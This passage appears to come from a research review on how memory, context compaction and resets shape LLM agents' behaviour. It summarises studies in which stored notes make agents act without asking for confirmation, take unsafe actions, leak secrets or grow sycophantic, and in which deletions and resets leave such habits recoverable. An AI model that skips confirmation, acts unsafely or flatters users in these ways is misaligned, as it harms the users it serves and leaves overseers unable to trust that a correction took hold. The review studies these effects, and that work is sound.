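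The two histories shifted different biases. Agents from the social network showed more in-group bias and a stronger preference for immediate rewards, while those from the simulated economy placed more value on things they already owned and were less averse to losses. These were among the largest changes. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that quick reactions and group pressure on the social network, and repeated gains and losses in the economy, might explain them.

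These explanations came after the results, and similar ones could be invented for almost any pattern. The experiment also had only three repetitions, and it compared a full memory with a fresh one, without testing filler text of equal length. Length alone, however, would probably have shifted the same biases in similar ways under both histories. The shifts differed, which suggests that content mattered, although the memories also differed in format and size.

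The bias tests recorded agents' answers, which may change even when their actions don't. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both answers and actions in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models about moral dilemmas, requests that raised safety concerns, and political issues, and recorded which action each model chose in related tasks. The models then debated another model, faced attempts at persuasion, read long texts, or did research. Afterward, the researchers repeated the questions and tasks with that material still in the context.

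| Model and activity | Changed stated position | Changed action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 55% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13% | 26% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position less than half as often as GPT-5 did, but changed its actions about equally often. An interviewer who heard only their stated positions would have judged Claude Sonnet 4 more stable. During persuasion, stated positions shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The percentages probably overstate influence somewhat, because any difference between the first and second answer counted as a change, including differences due to random sampling.

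Geng and colleagues also looked for the sentences in the reading material that were responsible, by blanking out up to 200 of those closest in meaning to each political question. Grok 4's stated positions still shifted in 83% to 90% of cases after it read conservative texts. The influence seems to have come from the text as a whole, so deleting the relevant sentences could not have removed it.

### One note between two copies

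If an operator started two copies of Sonnet-4.6 and gave one a two-sentence note about not asking for confirmation, the copy with the note would act without asking 79% of the time on the everyday-life tasks, and the other copy 0.4% of the time. Someone who saw only their behaviour might take them for different models, or for the same model with different training. The gap would appear in tasks about schools, housing, finance and immigration, because Sonnet-4.6's rate with notes was at least 66% in every category of everyday life that Liang and colleagues tested.

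Memory can also affect behaviour other than confirmation. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* stored traits such as impatience, thrift or appetite for risk in the memories of agents running on seven leading models. The traits affected how the agents used tools, even in situations where the traits did not apply. An automated process had searched for scenarios likely to produce this effect, so the results show that it can happen, not how common it is.

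If the weak claim is right, deleting the note would make the two copies alike again in their next fresh session. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of self-modifying agents, included a condition that restored the original self-description and emptied the memory. The model then received input identical to that in the control condition, so the remaining difference was "zero by construction", apart from sampling noise. The deletion has to be complete, though, because the agent may already have left traces of the note in other records or files.

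The size of the effect also depends on the weights. The same kind of note that moved Sonnet-4.6 by almost 80 percentage points moved Fable-5 by about 4. Copies of Fable-5 would therefore diverge much less because of such notes, at least in this habit.

### Memories that nobody scripted

This shows that a memory can be enough to make two copies differ, but when copies have diverged on their own, the cause may instead be their repositories or other surroundings.

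The scripted memories were also unusually clean. Each session encouraged one habit, the researchers built the test tasks so that this habit would do damage, and the harness loaded the whole memory every time. After a month of work, the payments agent would have many notes, some outdated and some contradictory, and the harness might load only a few for a given task. Liang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

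They tested whether unrelated text would dilute the effect. With about 1,200 characters about the user's hobbies already in the memory file, the rate of unsafe actions changed by at most five percentage points. At about 2,300 characters, Sonnet-4.6's average rate fell from 80% to 53%, mainly because it wrote fewer standing rules. The rules it did write had nearly their full effect. But 2,300 characters is only about a tenth of what Claude Code can load from its index file.

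Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, came closer to natural conditions by letting memory build up over long series of ordinary office tasks. In one series, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse. The emails themselves became more sensitive, so unsafe responses accumulated with and without memory, and simply counting them over time would have been misleading. The researchers therefore saved the memory at several points and tested each saved version on the same fixed set of requests, alongside a run without memory.

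Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that unsafe responses caused by memory became more frequent as the memory grew. Changing the order of the earlier tasks made little difference, which suggests that the content mattered more than the sequence. However, they counted a case only if the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it, so the measure leaves out any harm that memory prevented. Many of the cases were leaks, such as one patient's details appearing in a reply to another patient. A leak shows that stored information resurfaced, which is different from a lasting habit. Their tests of OpenClaw-style agents come closer to showing habits, because an agent could expose passwords by following a workflow it had written down itself.

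Context from real conversations can also change a model's behavior. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of context from 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile condensed from this context increased its tendency to agree with the user by 45%. Some models also became more agreeable when given invented context, so part of the change may depend little on whose history the model reads.

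Memories that accumulate naturally may change an agent's behavior suddenly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that learned from its own past tasks behaved safely for dozens of rounds, and then its safety collapsed at round 60. The researchers suspect that specific incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a change. If so, two copies could behave alike for weeks and then diverge within a day, and a test that cleared their memories before that day would reveal no difference caused by memory.

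## Resetting an agent and what a reset leaves behind

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what a fresh session would read. An operator who wants to undo a month of drift in a working agent has a harder job, because the agent's history is stored in several places and the usual commands clear only some of them. People use the word "reset" for at least four different operations.

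| Operation | Persona prompt | Conversation history | Memory store | Files, sent messages, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh start without memory | Reloaded as it stands | Emptied | Emptied or not loaded | Unchanged |
| Compaction | Usually kept or put back | Replaced with a summary | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deletion of selected records | Unchanged | Unchanged until the session ends | Chosen records removed, though copies may remain | Unchanged |
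| Restoring an earlier persona file | Earlier version put back | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A new session often doesn't start fresh, because a harness such as Claude Code reloads saved notes unless the operator removes them or switches memory off. If a habit survives a "reset", it matters a great deal whether the operator only started a new session or also removed the notes or switched memory off.

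### What compaction drops

Compaction happens without anyone asking for a reset. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent traffic, found at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the main coding agents build each later summary on the previous one, so anything one summary omits is also unavailable to the next. Harnesses differ in what they preserve. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that Codex's command-line agent restores its initial context after compacting. Another agent keeps the full event log on disk but shows the model only the shortened version.

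Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what the summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. The rules appeared once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, since GPT models compacted often and also omitted the most rules. The omissions did not start the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction.

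Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They omitted only 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The payments agent's instruction to ask before touching the database is of the kind that summaries omit most often.

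### A change of manner that compaction left in place

A reset may have a different effect on habits that no one has put into words. Ding and colleagues studied one such habit, the cautious way assistants usually talk about themselves. A model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat tends to reply that it has no personal preferences. After hours of coding, the same model may answer "Python" and explain why.

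The researchers collected 57 long sessions from 29 donors, 32 recorded in Claude Code and 25 in Codex. They questioned offline copies taken at chosen points in a session, using a set of 25 questions, and based their main results on the five closest to coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer from 0 (a committed personal opinion) to 3 (the full assistant manner) without being shown which context had produced it.

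As a control, the model answered the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The measure of drift is the difference:

drift gap = score after filler − score after the real session

To compare 23 models, Ding and colleagues used a single Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, and asked their questions at 12 points along it. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of them.

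| Model | After filler | After the real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model kept its assistant manner throughout, as Llama did, or that it had little of that manner to lose, as with Opus 4.1, which gave personal opinions even after filler. All the models read a transcript that a Claude model had produced, so for other companies' models the test measured the influence of another model's session. Answers to plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, showed no comparable drift.

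The size of the effect depends heavily on the grader. Across all 57 sessions, with Sonnet 5 as the main model under test, the average gap was 0.165. When five judge models graded the answers, their averages ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, with a consensus of only 0.037. The ranking of models was steadier, and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B drifted in all 57 sessions. Among the newer models added in September 2026, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none. The manner can therefore loosen a great deal in some models, but an average over models is a poor guide to any one of them.

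Across the sessions' 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 after a compaction, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019. Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to treat anything within ±0.08 as no meaningful change. That margin is wide compared with the average gap of 0.165, and the interval is consistent with compaction removing nearly half of the drift. In the session used for the model comparison, the researchers took their snapshots 100 steps after each compaction, but in a separate test Sonnet 4.6 had drifted within 25 steps of the session's start. The results rule out a lasting reset, but a compaction could have restored the old manner briefly before further work brought the drift back.

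Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens worked much better. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and had it practise a terse reply. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. An exchange in the same format about unit conversions raised it to 2.00, so some of the gain came from any orderly interruption. The rest is unsurprising, because the reminder nearly gives the model the answer that earns full marks. Giving the instruction twice, without the practice reply, did slightly better, at 2.99.

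This drift is not evidence that a session's particular history made the agent an individual. When Ding and colleagues replaced the real session with a shuffled one, the scores differed by 0.018, and when they used an unrelated session, the scores differed by 0.013. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The payments agent and the photo agent would both loosen up after a month of coding, for the same reason. Each would differ from a new copy but remain much like the other, so someone who tested only one agent before and after could mistake a general effect of coding sessions for a character particular to that agent.

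Task knowledge was more specific. The researchers measured how closely a model's next tool call matched the call recorded in the session, after the model had read either the real session or an unrelated one. For Sonnet 4.6, reading the real session improved the match by 0.324 when the next step continued the same task, but by only 0.024 when the task changed. The comparison uses just 7 and 10 pairs, but it fits the ordinary explanation that the session text supplied file names and error messages the model needed.

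### Putting the old self-description back

An operator who dislikes how an agent has changed may first check its persona file, which is short and easy to compare with an earlier version. *Layered Mutability* tested whether restoring the file also restores the earlier behaviour. The paper uses the term "ratchet" for the danger that memories written in the meantime will preserve the changed behaviour after the file is restored.

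The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one called for decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was active, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted speed, and it decided what to remember. It then gave advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to install a security patch with incomplete information. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7.

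| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Accumulated | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Accumulated | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The share of the change that survived is

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes the complementary measure, recovery, which would be 0.32 here, meaning that restoring the file undid about a third of the shift.

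This is a small result, and the paper presents it as preliminary. It reports one run on five tasks, without uncertainty intervals, and a one-point change on one task would move the ratio by 0.04. The larger problem is that one of the user's messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness for this team. An agent with the careful description throughout might have stored the same request and followed it just as readily. The experiment has no such agent, so it cannot show whether the remaining behaviour came from the edited persona or from the user's remembered preference. It does show that an operator who restores only the persona file can leave most of a behaviour in place.

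An accident produced the opposite case, in which an agent kept its conversation history, including everything it had said, but lost its persona prompt. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to treat Paul as somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the fault to the harness, which supplied the persona prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one.

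Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. After 1 to 15 automated status checks, a message from a person triggered the fault in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona prompt and in none of 20 with it. Restoring the prompt at that point fixed all ten sessions in which he tried it. Conversation history could also preserve the persona, which survived in all 20 sessions where a conversation with many references to Paul came just before the first turn without the prompt.

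Some of the affected agents appeared to recover once the user corrected them. But when asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 such agents still answered primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. This change was not apparent in ordinary conversation.

Restoring the persona prompt worked completely for Paul but only partly for the agent in the ratchet experiment. One plausible reason is that Paul's history agreed with the restored prompt, while the other agent's memories conflicted with it. The comparison can only suggest this explanation, because the two studies used different models and one measured a claim about identity while the other measured a style of advice.

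### Deleted records and their copies

Reversing the ratchet by deleting the memories responsible for it requires finding every copy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists where copies can remain: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent drew from experience, stores it shares with other agents, and audit records.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what deletion leaves behind by planting random codes, which a model cannot guess, in chat histories. They deleted the codes in several ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table gives the share of codes they recovered in a test on 50 histories.

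| What the store held | What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw conversation | Nothing | 79% | 70% |
| Raw conversation | The original text | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries of key facts | Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Summaries of key facts | The original text only | 21% | 22% |
| Summaries of key facts | The original text and its trace in the summaries | 0% | 0% |

Summarising had already removed most of the codes. Deleting only the original removed none of the rest. Methods that also dealt with the summaries removed all of them, whether by rewriting the summaries, purging the code from every layer or replacing it with a marker.

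A recovered item could come from somewhere other than the deleted record. To control for this, *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) paired each agent that had seen a secret and then lost the record with one that had never seen it. A single question recovered the secret from about two thirds of the exposed agents, which ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, and from none of the others. The agents' summaries copied their sources word for word, so real summaries might leak less. But even when only separate parts of the secret survived, with a public rule for combining them, three small models rebuilt it in 62% to 99% of cases.

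Saleh and colleagues also recorded whether the recovered secret went back into memory and whether it appeared in a later session. A habit could return the same way. If an agent works out a deleted rule from what is left and writes it down again, the next session starts with that rule.

An agent may also be able to deduce something from its records that none of them states. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote long conversations containing 456 secrets, each stated openly somewhere and also deducible from other messages. After they deleted the open statement, models given the related messages still deduced 85% to 99% of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% could still be deduced. These figures are high by design, because the researchers ensured that each secret could be deduced from several combinations of messages.

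When the agents had to find the messages themselves, deleting the open statement reduced correct answers in one memory system from over 90% to between 57% and 60%. Nearly all the secrets could still be deduced, but the agent's search had failed to bring the right messages together. This finding is the more useful one for reset tests, because an agent that no longer shows a habit may likewise still have the notes that would revive it, and a later task could lead the harness to load them.

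Deleting selected conversation turns and everything derived from them can come close to a complete wipe of an agent's memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a memory system whose summaries each draw on more than a hundred turns, partly through earlier summaries. If a summary depends on 100 turns and the operator deletes 1% of all turns at random, the chance that all of its sources survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In the paper's data, removing everything derived from 1% of the turns would erase 74.8% of the derived memories.

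All four studies traced facts. Researchers cannot search a store for a habit the way Chen and colleagues searched for a code. A tendency to ask for reviews, for example, may rest on dozens of entries that never mention it.

### After a complete wipe

If an operator empties the memory store with all its summaries, ends the conversation and restores the original persona prompt, then by the weak claim the agent is now the same as a new copy. The reset doesn't change the repository, the sent messages or the other agents' notes.

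*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures of this kind by what happened outside the agent. If a temporary error caused the failure and the agent only read information, restarting it from an earlier point is enough. If the cause is still there, such as an email with a malicious instruction, the restarted agent may read it and fail again. If the agent changed something, someone has to repair each change separately, and a payment or a sent message may be impossible to undo.

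The same surroundings can also preserve useful work. In the benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4 performed as well after 16 or more compactions as after a few. The researchers think compaction did little harm on such tasks because the agents could reread the files they had written whenever a summary left something out. Agents could not recover rules this way if the rules existed only in the conversation.

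An agent's surroundings could restore its role after a reset. Suppose the payments agent answers 18 of the team's 20 database questions each week and asks a person for approval before any change. The operator wipes it on a Sunday night. On Monday the reviewing agent, whose own notes still list the payments agent as the database contact, sends it a question about a new table. The payments agent opens the repository to find the answer and sees a checklist it wrote before the reset, with approval as the first item. It follows the checklist, answers the question and saves a note that it handles database changes. By Friday it has answered 17 of 20 questions and asked for approval before every change.

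Any new copy with the same persona prompt, placed at the same address, would have received the same question and found the same checklist, so the logs don't show that the agent's character survived the loss of its memory. The agent's new note makes the role harder to remove, because a second wipe would also have to deal with the surroundings.

To find the cause, the operator could repeat the wipe and also delete the entry in the reviewing agent's notes. Suppose the payments agent then receives only 10 of the 20 questions, and the photo agent the rest, but the payments agent still asks for approval on every change. That would mean the role depended on the reviewing agent's notes, while the habit probably comes from the checklist. The operator could test this by removing the checklist and wiping the agent again. If the requests for approval continued, the operator would have to look at the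 repository's automatic checks, the persona prompt and the model's ordinary behaviour without any history.

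## Exchanging memories between agents that run on the same model

Wiping the payments agent's memory can help an operator find out where its habits came from. To find out whether the photo agent would pick up those habits, the operator has to give it the payments agent's memory. In November 2026, Alisch and colleagues reported exchanging memories between agents in a simulated social world. Theirs is the most thorough published exchange between agents on one model.

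### Fifty agents and an authoritarian newcomer

The world contains fifty agents that all run on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each has a memory store that it writes itself and a fixed persona prompt that describes an invented person. The agents have no task. They wake when a notification arrives or after 30 minutes without activity. They can then post on a public feed, send private messages, use group workspaces, write to memory or stop. The researchers served the model on their own machines, so no provider could replace the weights during the experiment.

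The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting state, so the runs differed only because of random sampling and timing. In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then settled on a few partners. The researchers counted two agents as a lasting pair if they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. The average run produced about 81 such pairs out of a possible 1,225.

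Every run began with empty memories, so each new run amounted to resetting all fifty agents and their surroundings at once. Of the 544 pairs that formed in at least one run, 370 formed in only one. Sociable agents pair up often, so some pairs would repeat by chance. Allowing for that, about 12 pairs would be expected to form in four or more runs, but 23 did. The personas therefore made some pairs more likely, but most pairings depended on how a particular run unfolded. In ten runs on another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed four or more times.

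For the transplants, Alisch and colleagues added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate run. They gave its memory store to copies of twenty ordinary agents, which kept their own personas. They also gave copies of the authoritarian agent the memories that the twenty ordinary agents had built up in one of the earlier runs. Both kinds of copy came from ten checkpoints, all taken after the agents had begun to write memories.

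Each copy then worked through 40 tasks offline, for a total of nearly 16,000 sessions. The researchers used the answers to compute 105 measures of personality and behaviour, put these on a common scale and calculated how far each copy was from the average ordinary agent. A score of 0 is that average, and 1 is the farthest the unaltered authoritarian agent got from it at any checkpoint.

### What the four distances show

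| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

Ordinary agents have a distance above 0 because each of them differs a little from their average. Using their mean of 0.187 as the baseline, the transfer index, which runs from 0 at the recipient's baseline to 1 at the donor's, comes to:

memory alone: (0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.59

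persona alone: (0.567 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 0.53

Alisch and colleagues say both transplants moved the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. That figure fits the raw distances better than it fits these indices.

Either transplant moved an agent more than halfway, and the two indices add up to 1.12. They cannot be shares of a single whole. The reason is that memory and persona overlap in their effects, which the interaction term measures:

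0.898 − 0.604 − 0.567 + 0.187 = −0.086

The authoritarian memory adds 0.417 to an agent's distance if its persona is ordinary, but only 0.331 if its persona is already authoritarian. The authoritarian persona adds 0.380 if the memory is ordinary and 0.294 if it is authoritarian. Each adds less when the other is present because both make the agent insist on obedience.

No single percentage can describe how much of the difference memory causes, because the figure depends on whether the memory or the persona is changed first. If someone turns an ordinary agent into the authoritarian one by changing its memory and then its persona, memory accounts for 59% of the distance and persona for 41%. If they change the persona first, memory accounts for 47%. The data don't favour either order.

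Geometry may explain some of the overlap, because the sizes of two shifts in different directions don't simply add up. Shifts of 0.604 and 0.567 at right angles would combine to 0.83 by Pythagoras' theorem, even if neither weakened the other. Distance from the centre also has no direction, so an agent could be 0.604 away without resembling the donor at all. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the altered agents lay between the ordinary group and the authoritarian agent when the researchers projected the measures onto two dimensions.

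Memory affected the agents slightly more than persona did. The average difference was 0.037, with a 90% interval from 0.011 to 0.063, and memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. For the first pair the researchers tested, the difference was +0.020 or −0.020 depending on which runs they used to put the measures on a common scale.

The spread of the results also suggests that memory matters. The distances had a standard deviation of 0.043 when twenty different personas carried the same authoritarian memory, and 0.075 when the same authoritarian persona carried twenty different memories. Alisch and colleagues conclude that the choice of memory matters more than the choice of persona. But an agent with its own persona produced each of the twenty memories, so differences between personas also contribute to the larger figure.

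The comparison lacks two useful controls: an ordinary agent with another ordinary agent's memory, and the authoritarian persona with an empty memory. Without the empty-memory control, the drop from 0.898 to 0.567 could come from losing the authoritarian notes or from gaining ordinary ones. The first checkpoint might have supplied this control, since every memory was still empty then, but the researchers excluded it.

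### Swaps in a running world

Alisch and colleagues tested transplants among other agents by restarting the authoritarian agent's world several times from its final state. They changed nothing in one restart, and in others they altered one or two agents and let the world run for another day.

These live transplants moved the conversation history together with the memory store, so they do not show what effect the notes alone would have had. This report calls the history and memory store together the agent's "state". It calls the agent's account in the world, including the accounts it follows, the agent's "seat". In a state transplant, the persona prompt stays with the seat.

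The first live test exchanged states between the authoritarian agent and an ordinary one.

| Persona | State | Actions in 24 hours | Items read | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 | 4 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The authoritarian agent had stopped acting on the platforms before the original run ended, though it still woke up and wrote a few lines of reasoning. An ordinary agent that received its state also stopped acting. When the authoritarian agent received an ordinary agent's state, it resumed acting but took only 4 actions, compared with the donor's 49. The transfer index for the number of actions is therefore 1 in the first direction and 0.08 in the second. The abstract's summary, that an agent restarted with another's state behaves like that agent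 "from its next turn on", fits the transfer of inactivity much better than the transfer of activity.

The clearest result was in the agents' narration, the text they wrote before acting or stopping. In every turn, the narration was closer to that of the donor's unaltered copy than to that of the agent's own (45 of 45 turns in one direction of the swap and 43 of 43 in the other). The researchers scored similarity in vocabulary from 0 to 1, giving more weight to distinctive words. The ordinary agent with the authoritarian state scored 0.47 against the donor's unaltered copy and 0.01 against its own. The authoritarian agent with the ordinary state scored 0.22 and 0.06.

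Those counts are less decisive than they look, because all 45 turns come from one agent in one run and start from the same transplanted history. That history also contains the donor's earlier output, and a model that reads many pages of an agent deciding to do nothing may keep doing nothing, whatever its notes contain. A silent donor is therefore a poor choice for a live test.

### Leonard, Jacquelynn and Mary

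A second test used two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Leonard's lasting partner was an agent called Mary, while Jacquelynn had a different partner. The researchers exchanged the two agents' states but kept their personas in place, and again ran the world for a day.

With Leonard's state, Jacquelynn's seat sent 1,148 messages addressed to particular agents, compared with 53 in the unaltered run. All 53 had gone to Jacquelynn's own partner, whereas after the swap 37% of the messages went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to hers. The seat took on Leonard's habit of messaging other agents but did it far more often than Leonard had, which is why its message rate has a transfer index of 4.7.

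Leonard's seat, now with Jacquelynn's state, sent 272 messages, all to Mary. The seat still followed Mary's account, so the agent kept receiving her posts and answering them, not because the new state contained any attachment to her. It replied in private messages, as Jacquelynn had, whereas Leonard had replied in public. The follow connection is a small example of state in an agent's surroundings that a transplant does not move.

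Mary's behavior is more surprising because nobody had edited her memory. In the unaltered run she addressed 574 messages to Leonard's seat. After the swap she addressed none to it, even though the agent in that seat wrote to her all day, and she sent 30 to Jacquelynn's seat, which now had Leonard's state. Alisch and colleagues conclude that the partnership followed the transplanted state within a day. Mary's attention did move in that direction, but 30 messages is far fewer than 574, so the evidence that the old partnership ended is stronger than the evidence that a new one began.

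In the coding team, this would mean that a reviewing agent might stop sending database questions to the payments agent's address once the agent there began to behave differently. Whether it stopped would depend on how it chose whom to ask. Mary could respond to whoever engaged her, but a reviewing agent with a fixed contact in its notes might never notice the change.

In a third test, Leonard and Jacquelynn kept their states and exchanged persona prompts. The table compares the average transfer indices from this test with those from the state transplants, measured over the first 20 hours.

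| Measure | State exchanged | Persona exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Traits expressed | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of items read | 0.9 | 1.0 |

An agent's activity level depended about equally on its persona prompt and its state. The medium it used, its narration and the traits it expressed followed the state, and hardly moved toward the donor's when only the prompt changed. But when an agent was given another agent's state, the wording of its sent messages moved toward the donor's and still stayed closer to the agent's original wording, which Alisch and colleagues attribute to the persona prompt it had kept.

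The averages in the table rest on at most four seats for the state exchange and two for the persona exchange, and they hide large differences. Three of the four seats had narration indices between 0.84 and 1.4, so the fourth, Leonard's, must have been well below zero for the mean to be 0.59. Leonard's seat mostly answered Mary's posts and kept sounding like itself under either exchange. The index for how far an agent's messages shifted to the donor's circle of partners was only 0.32. Even this may overstate the transfer, because one donor's circle consisted of the busiest public posters, whom any newly talkative agent would probably contact.

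### How far these results extend

The offline result held for all twenty recipients but rests on one authoritarian donor, and an extreme donor is likely to influence its notes unusually strongly. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that with other donors, persona might dominate memory or the reverse. The transplants also used only one model, and the effect could well be weaker on another, since Liang and colleagues' notes affected some models far more than others. The live evidence comes from two pairs of agents, with one day-long run for each condition.

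Another difficulty is that the agents began with different personas. Alisch and colleagues write that "experience alone is sufficient to move an agent's measured behavior", but they transplanted notes that an authoritarian persona had chosen to write. The experiment is good evidence that text can carry a way of behaving from one agent to another, but it does not show whether two agents with the same prompt would come to differ in this way through experience. Testing that requires agents that start out alike.

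### Records of useful peers

In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) use six agents that share one model and one set of instructions. Each question requires facts from two text passages. Two agents receive one of these passages each, and the other four each receive an irrelevant passage. None of the agents knows who has which passage. Each agent gives a first answer, then in each of three rounds reads another agent's latest answer and revises its own.

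The language model does not choose whom to consult. A selection algorithm does, using a numerical record for each ordered pair of agents, such as how useful agent 4's answers have been to agent 1. It picks the peer with the highest expected usefulness, plus a bonus for peers about which it has little data. After each revision, it updates the record with a reward:

reward = ½ × (improvement in score + new score)

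The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If agent 1 improves from 0.4 to 0.8 after reading agent 4's answer, the reward is half the sum of its gain and its final score, ½ × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.6. If it stays at 0.8, the gain is 0 and the reward is 0.4.

The same two agents held the evidence throughout, so it was worth remembering which agents had it. After the algorithm had learned for 40 questions, Chu and colleagues gave the agents 40 new questions with records that were empty, matched to the right peers, or shuffled so that most described the wrong peer. They repeated this twelve times on each of two models, with different agents holding the evidence.

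| Matched records compared with empty ones | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of another agent with evidence | +4.88 points (0.77 to 9.00) | +4.09 points (1.80 to 6.37) |
| Shortfall from always choosing the best peer | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Score of final answers, out of 100 | −1.26 points (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. With matched records, agents on both models consulted the well-informed peers more often, but their final answers did not detectably improve. The records mainly gave agents a head start. On Gemma, the matched group's lead in choosing agents with evidence, including themselves, shrank from 9.6 points in the first 20 questions to 2.2 in the last 20 as the other group learned, while on Qwen the lead lasted.

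The shuffled records help show whether it mattered that each record described the right peer. On Qwen, agents with shuffled records had the same shortfall as agents with empty ones, so records of past experience did not help when they described the wrong peers. On Gemma, the difference between matched and shuffled records was too uncertain to interpret. The shuffle was incomplete. It left each agent's record of itself in place and sometimes swapped the two evidence holders' records with each other, so about a third of the records learned about evidence holders were still assigned to an evidence holder.

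The agents exchanged only short answers, not passages or reasoning, which helps explain why accuracy did not improve. On Qwen, agents that consulted another agent found an answer better than their own 20.9% of the time with matched records and 18.7% with empty ones. That difference of 2.2 percentage points cannot raise accuracy much, and the agents did not reliably adopt the better answers. One agent changed its correct answer, "Mumbai", to "Unknown" after reading a peer's "Unknown".

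Chu and colleagues also tested outdated records. Using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, they moved the evidence to agents that had previously held irrelevant passages. Agents with the old records then scored 1.50 points lower than agents with empty records, compared with 0.11 points lower when the evidence stayed in place. The difference between these two effects, the study's main measure, has an interval of −3.50 to +0.73 points, so it may be due to chance.

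The model never reads these records, unlike the notes in the social world. They are stored in the selection algorithm and affect the model only by determining whose answer enters its context. If an operator cleared every note and conversation but overlooked the algorithm, the agent would still have its habit of consulting certain peers. This is consistent with the weak claim, since the agents still differ only in what they read, but a search of an agent's text files can miss one of its habits.

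Putting such records into the text does not necessarily help either. In one comparison group, the model itself chose which peer to consult during the first 40 questions. Before choosing, it read how often it had consulted each peer, the average reward from each, and several other statistics. On Qwen, the shortfall was about the same as with random choice, and the final answers scored 25.2 out of 100, versus 27.3 for random choice and 29.3 for the algorithm. On Gemma, the model did better than random choice, although it picked the same peer nearly every time. The prompt was a dense list of numbers, and a plain sentence such as "agent 4 usually has the answer" might have worked better.

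This experiment is only indirect evidence for the strong claim. Chu and colleagues changed which peer each record described, but they never gave one agent's records to another to see whether the second agent's choices would change to match them.

### Identical prompts and exchanged memories

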